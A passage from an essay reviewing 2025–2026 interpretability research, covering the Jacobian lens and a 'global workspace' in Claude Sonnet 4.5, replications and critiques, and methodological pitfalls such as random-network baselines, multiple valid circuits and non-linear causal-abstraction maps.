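In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a series of experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make a model more likely to use a certain word at some point, though not necessarily next. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, begins with a table of derivatives. For a tiny change in each entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, the table gives the resulting change in each entry of the final vector at the same or a later token t′. Averaging these tables over tokens and over 1,000 texts gives one matrix for each layer:

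J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The second formula turns an activation h into a ranked list of words. The average matters because a direction might raise the probability of "spider" in one text through some peculiarity of that text and lower it in the next. These effects cancel in the average, while a direction that raises the probability across many contexts keeps its high score. An older method, the logit lens, leaves J out and treats activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the final layer.

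Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations you can get by adding together a few of these directions, usually at most 25, each with a positive weight. It accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

#### One swap, several answers

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

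| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Spanish → French | Peseta | Franc |
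| Continue the passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The couplet began "The soldier marched into the night," and the model normally continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" when the model was about to start the second line. After the swap, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. If the model picked a rhyme only on reaching the end of the line, the swap should not have changed the earlier word.

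The most direct test of fracturing applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. At least for this example, the different answers draw on one shared state. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and it tended to fail where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its working representation of "seven" may not match the direction for the word.

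Swapping the intermediate concept was tested on 50 questions that, like the spider one, require an unstated intermediate step. It gave the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect earlier than a swap of the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. That suggests it wasn't replacing the answer directly, as it might if the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6". In that case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

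Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space affects the answer more than the part outside it. They found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

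#### Deleting it

The researchers next removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its choice of output. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from near perfect to near zero. The model's top prediction changed much less often in ordinary text, and its writing stayed fluent.

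The damage varied across fourteen tasks, but it didn't divide neatly between reasoning and everything else. Scores barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgements and finding an answer in a given passage. They fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. The model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working. Written steps can hold some of what the J-space otherwise would.

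### What bypasses the shared set

The experiment with the Spanish passage gives evidence for both unity and disunity. "Spanish" was present in the J-space in all of the tasks, but only some of them depended on it. Replacing it with "French" changed the language, author and currency the model named, as we would expect if a single state served all three. But the model kept writing in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence interrupting the passage, even though the swapped state now represented the passage as French. So the model has at least two ways of representing the language, and researchers can change one without changing the other.

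Line lengths give a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has used. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping numbers there did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear there, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore bring information into the J-space when a question requires it, though nobody has yet explained how.

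Gurnee and colleagues borrow the term "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes share information by putting it where all the others can use it. They support the comparison with measurements of the weights. In the middle of the network, feed-forward layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads is especially good at copying these directions from token to token.

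Patrick Butlin and three colleagues at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities question how unified the mechanisms are. In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* (Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that Anthropic invited, they distinguish a privileged set of representations from a privileged stream. In a set, each representation might have become widely usable for its own reasons and have little to do with the others. In a stream, shared mechanisms decide which representations get in, and those already there influence what comes next. They consider the evidence for a set strong, and see signs of a stream but aren't fully convinced. The lens picks out directions with large effects on later words, so it isn't very surprising that these directions influence many components.

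Multi-step arithmetic offers some support for a stream. While Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, so each intermediate result seems to feed the next. Limited capacity also offers some support. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. This looks like competition for space, although the lens may miss concepts that have no one-word name.

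### Replication and objections

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and, with two junior researchers, repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to some of it. He expected something like this because, if many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to share one direction for it.

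The replication partly succeeded. Experiments on several languages and on typing errors worked. Swaps that should change the model's reports of what it had thought of did so only weakly, but in the expected direction. The results on rhyme planning and arithmetic did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model.

Questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", are the most instructive case. Swapping the intermediate (France) seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer (Paris) turned out to be more effective. We would expect this if Qwen represents both France and Paris with a common direction for "Frenchness". It could then find the answer by adding "Frenchness" and "capital city", without first arriving at France and looking up its capital. In Sonnet 4.5, the difference in depth between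 the two swaps counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions his team gave Qwen were too easy to show which method it used.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (Hoel, 2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the method itself. He points out that the lens selects states by how strongly they dispose the model to produce words, so finding that these states control what the model reports is close to circular. He also notes that the logit lens, which measures even more directly what the model is about to write, recovers much of the same structure.

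This is a fair criticism of the reporting experiments, where Gurnee and colleagues themselves expected some relation by construction. It is a weaker criticism of the spider question. The direction for "ant" is defined by its tendency to produce the word "ant", but after the swap the model wrote "6". The definition doesn't guarantee that circuits for counting legs will use the same direction as circuits for naming animals.

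Hoel's second objection is that other models may not divide into layers as sharply as Sonnet 4.5 does. In Sonnet 4.5, the directions for words keep a similar arrangement from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, with sharp changes at both ends. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models, which found no such sharp division into three, though he doesn't want to rely on it too much. Nanda found a less distinct division in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the change is more gradual in some models and that they drew the late boundary partly after the fact. If this holds up, only some models may have a distinct workspace region. The swaps don't depend on sharp boundaries, though, and a shared format that changes gradually from layer to layer could still connect many skills.

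Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, are more enthusiastic, but they list several differences from a brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Loops between brain areas keep information active, but a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. A model can also look back at any earlier token equally easily, whereas people can hold only three or four items in mind.

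They also doubted at first that information enters the J-space in the all-or-nothing way they expect of a brain. Anthropic then tested this by blending the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. So the model usually settles on a single reading and passes that on, which makes its processing unified in one modest sense.

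### How unified people are

No person is unified in the sense that every mental process can use everything they know. Dehaene and Naccache mention visual illusions that change how large an object looks but need not affect how the hand reaches for it. They also mention choice blindness. In the classic experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face in the photograph they were given. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds resembles these invented explanations.

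Like models, people are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. If relying on a mix of mechanisms ruled out understanding, hardly anyone would understand logic. It seems more reasonable to require unity within a subject, with enough of it that the mechanism that represents the connections usually determines the answer. A doctor who applies what she knows about kidneys to diagnosis, dosage and diet understands kidneys, even if some of her prescribing is habit. By this standard, the France swap is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 has some unified knowledge of countries, though the lower success rate across all categories makes it hard to extend the claim to months or numbers.

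People can often correct an inconsistency once they notice it, such as calling a page French and then continuing it in Spanish. Researchers could test Sonnet 4.5 for the same ability by making the Spanish-to-French swap and having the model name the language and continue the passage in a single reply. They would then remove the swap and ask the model whether anything in its reply is inconsistent. GPT-4o recognized that its own lines did not rhyme, which suggests that a model may pass such a test, but it had already written the lines. A stricter version would leave the swap in place and check whether the model corrects itself without being asked.

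## What interpretability methods can and cannot prove

Swapping the model's representation of Spanish for French would test whether Sonnet 4.5 can correct itself only if the swap changed nothing else. Both sides of the debate rely on assumptions like this. Defenders of the interpretive view cite features and swaps as evidence of understanding, while critics use the same tools to find bags of heuristics.

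In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from AI research. In one demonstration, a simple probe could partly tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights. The probe worked because the activations still depended on the words in each review, even though the model had learned nothing.

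### Features in an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a label for each feature they sampled, then used the label to judge whether tokens marked in other texts activated the feature. In many comparisons, the labels were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

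An autoencoder can find a direction for the word "bridge" even in a random network, because the network scrambles the word's vector in a similar way each time. "The word bridge" is then an accurate label. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, label accuracy fell to about chance. They also found a difference between trained and random networks that the label scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few.

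A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned concepts. The result casts much less doubt on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to the bridge in Greek, in Korean and in photographs. Nothing in a random network would link these, and steering such a network could not produce a coherent answer about orange towers. Other measures also distinguish trained networks from random ones better. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) reports that autoencoders generally scored significantly higher on a trained Pythia model than on its untrained version, but warns that most of its measures are not meant for comparing different models.

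A second kind of baseline keeps the trained language model but makes the autoencoder partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features reveal a chosen property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
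| How well editing features changes the output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers also built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations quite well using the wrong features.

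These results are stronger evidence than those of Heap and colleagues against treating an autoencoder's features as the model's own list of concepts, a reading that feature splitting had already made doubtful. Successful edits don't support that reading, because edits worked just as well with partly random features. But the results don't affect findings made without an autoencoder, such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board.

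### Several circuits for one behaviour

The logical function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests could identify the algorithm a network uses. They trained networks small enough for every possible circuit to be listed. One of these networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that each gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both passed the swapping tests perfectly, and there were 159 ways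 of matching them to the neurons.

The count is high partly because the definition treats a circuit with one harmless connection added as a new circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation. They also found that widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

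The number of alternative explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, up to about four. A language model does a huge number of tasks with the same weights, so it may allow fewer alternatives than a network that only computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate it.

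Two explanations can both fit the evidence because the network contains two working mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both a route to "Austin" through "Texas" and a shortcut, so an account of either one is correct but incomplete. In other cases, the experiments done so far do not distinguish between two descriptions, though a better-chosen intervention might do so.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation only has to let us predict and control what the network does. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Prediction and control are enough for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but not for Beckmann and Queloz, who ascribe understanding according to the kind of mechanism a model contains. All 85 circuits compute XOR, so we can be confident that the network computes it. But two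 equally predictive explanations could leave open whether a language model adds with one shared representation of number or with many separate heuristics.

### Maps that do the work themselves

To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's intermediate steps to parts of the network's activations. They then swap one of those parts between two inputs and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind this is called causal abstraction. The match depends on a reversible map φ, which rewrites an activation h as a list of values, some of them standing for steps of the algorithm. A swap then consists of three operations:

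1. compute φ(h) for both inputs;
2. replace one value for the first input with the corresponding value for the second;
3. use φ in reverse to turn the altered list back into an activation, and let the network continue.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, if φ, the map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every answer can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

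A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network says whether the sum of two numbers from 0 to 3 is odd or even, and does it purely by lookup. It assigns each of the 16 pairs an arbitrary slot number and stores an answer for each slot. Three of the slots are:

| Pair | Slot | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 11 | even |
| 2 and 0 | 6 | even |
| 0 and 3 | 14 | odd |

A researcher suspects that the network checks whether each number is odd and then compares the results. To test this, she runs the network on 1 and 3, but replaces "the first number is odd" with the value from 2 and 0, "the first number is even". With one even and one odd number, the suspected algorithm predicts "odd". To make the same change in the network, she uses a map that rewrites slot 11, which represents 1 and 3, as "first odd, second odd", plus whatever else distinguishes this pair from the others.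 She changes the first entry to "first even", and the reverse map gives slot 14. The network looks up slot 14 and outputs "odd", as predicted.

With a suitable map, every such test succeeds, even though the network never checks whether anything is odd. Only the map contains that information. Another map would match the same lookup table to a different algorithm, which divides the sum by 4 and checks whether the remainder is even.

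If the map must be linear, it can only rescale a slot number, which is a single number, so the swap replaces the whole of slot 11 with slot 6. The network then outputs "even", and the match fails. A linear map can isolate "the first number is odd" only if some direction in the network's activations already encodes that information.

Sutter and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. In one example, a model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". They tested an algorithm that starts by determining the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models in 100 percent of swaps, even though these models can't do the task. The match with a linear map roughly followed how well a model did the task during training, and came close to perfect only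 at the end.

One reason to restrict the maps to linear ones is that attention heads and feed-forward layers start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can directly use information that lies along a direction. But models don't store everything this way, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps. Even linear maps sometimes produced the right answers more often than the network did on its own, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

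A more practical safeguard is to test a map on unfamiliar cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on one set of names, and it failed on another. If it had found the model's own record of name order, it should have worked for any names.

The edits to Othello-GPT meet these standards fairly well. Li and colleagues used a non-linear probe, which could have computed the board state itself rather than read it from the model, as in the jet-stream objection. But the same kind of probe performed badly on an untrained network, and Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by adding simple directions to the model's activations.

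### Swaps that open an unused route

Even a linear swap can change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x, and computes

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The number normally travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in the activation for 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is what we would expect if the network stored its number along this direction, even though h₃ still holds 1. The output changed because the swap used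 the difference between the inputs in h₁ to activate h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a name task like the one with Juana and Kristi. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, each so that swapping activations along it would make the wrong name more likely than the right one. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's advantage over the wrong one, where 100 percent means no advantage remains.

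| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole layer even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem.

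Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" because the same test also rejects a genuine direction, h₃ in the copying network, the unit that everyone agrees carries the number. Swapping 5 into 1 along h₃ gives 5, but only 1.8 without the part that the output can't read. They also point out that the swaps in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

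The objection to the test is correct, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the copying network. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because swapping the whole layer had the opposite effect from swapping one direction within it. Few answers changed, but Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

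Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream safer, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT and the swap of France for China were both made there. Edits to stored facts need more caution. Makelov and colleagues show that editing a feed-forward layer can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome whether or not that layer stores the tower's location, so a successful edit does not show where the fact is stored.

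### The prompts without an explanation

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of their prompts. Their paper, published in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, describes its examples as success cases.

Suppose researchers trace 100 prompts, get a clear picture of 25, and find step-by-step reasoning in 20 of those. That is 80 percent of the clear cases, but the share among all 100 could be from 20 to 95 percent. The clear cases are also unlikely to be typical. Two distinct steps are easier to recognise than hundreds of weak cues that each contribute a little to the answer, so the published examples probably make models look tidier than they are.

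Critics also select their evidence. A collection of riddles that models get wrong does not show how often models fail, and Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristics only in arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly. Selection can also come from the tool itself, which is Hoel's complaint about the Jacobian lens.

Reporting every prompt tested, including the ones that yielded nothing, would help reduce false findings. Psychologists responded to a run of false findings partly by registering their hypotheses before collecting data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends borrowing such reforms. Interpretability researchers could choose a random sample of prompts in advance and publish the result for each.

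### Proposed standards

The same paper recommends that researchers state what they want to explain, which explanations they considered, how uncertain the result is, and how it compares with a random baseline. The baseline need not take much computation. If the real model scores higher than all 20 randomised versions in the same analysis, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under 5 percent. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses.

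The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on common tasks. One part scores how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task, and the other scores how well it locates a particular variable in the activations. Distributed alignment search did best in the second part. It trains a linear map so that swapping activations between inputs changes the output as an algorithm predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons in that part. Makelov and colleagues had used distributed alignment search to find their misleading direction in GPT-2, so even the top-ranked method can need further checks in a particular case.

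Also in 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi drew criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science. They say an explanation should fit the data, be simple, unify different findings, and make claims that could turn out false. They see promise in compact proofs, which use an account of a network's mechanism to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain level. A vague account gives a long proof or a weak guarantee, so the proof's length and the strength of its guarantee can be used to measure the quality of the explanation. But simplicity won't always decide between rival explanations, as with the XOR networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for a clearer definition of it.

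### From one mechanism to a whole model

These methods can strongly support a claim that specifies a model, a mechanism and a task. For example, one could claim that Sonnet 4.5 uses a single internal state for France when it answers questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Researchers can test this by swapping the state, comparing the effect with that of random directions, and trying new questions and other countries. If the claim is wrong, some of these tests should show that.

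"Sonnet 4.5 understands geography" is a much larger claim. To support it, researchers would have to test a representative sample of geography questions and find that mechanisms of this kind usually determine the answers. A claim about language models in general would also need evidence from many models, and Nanda's team failed to reproduce the results on rhyme planning in Qwen.

The general deflationary claim is also hard to prove because it requires showing that something is absent. Researchers can show that a model contains a circuit that tracks a situation by finding one, but failing to find one shows little unless the method would probably have detected it. In the artificial test, most of the autoencoder designs missed more than 90 percent of the features that the researchers knew were there.
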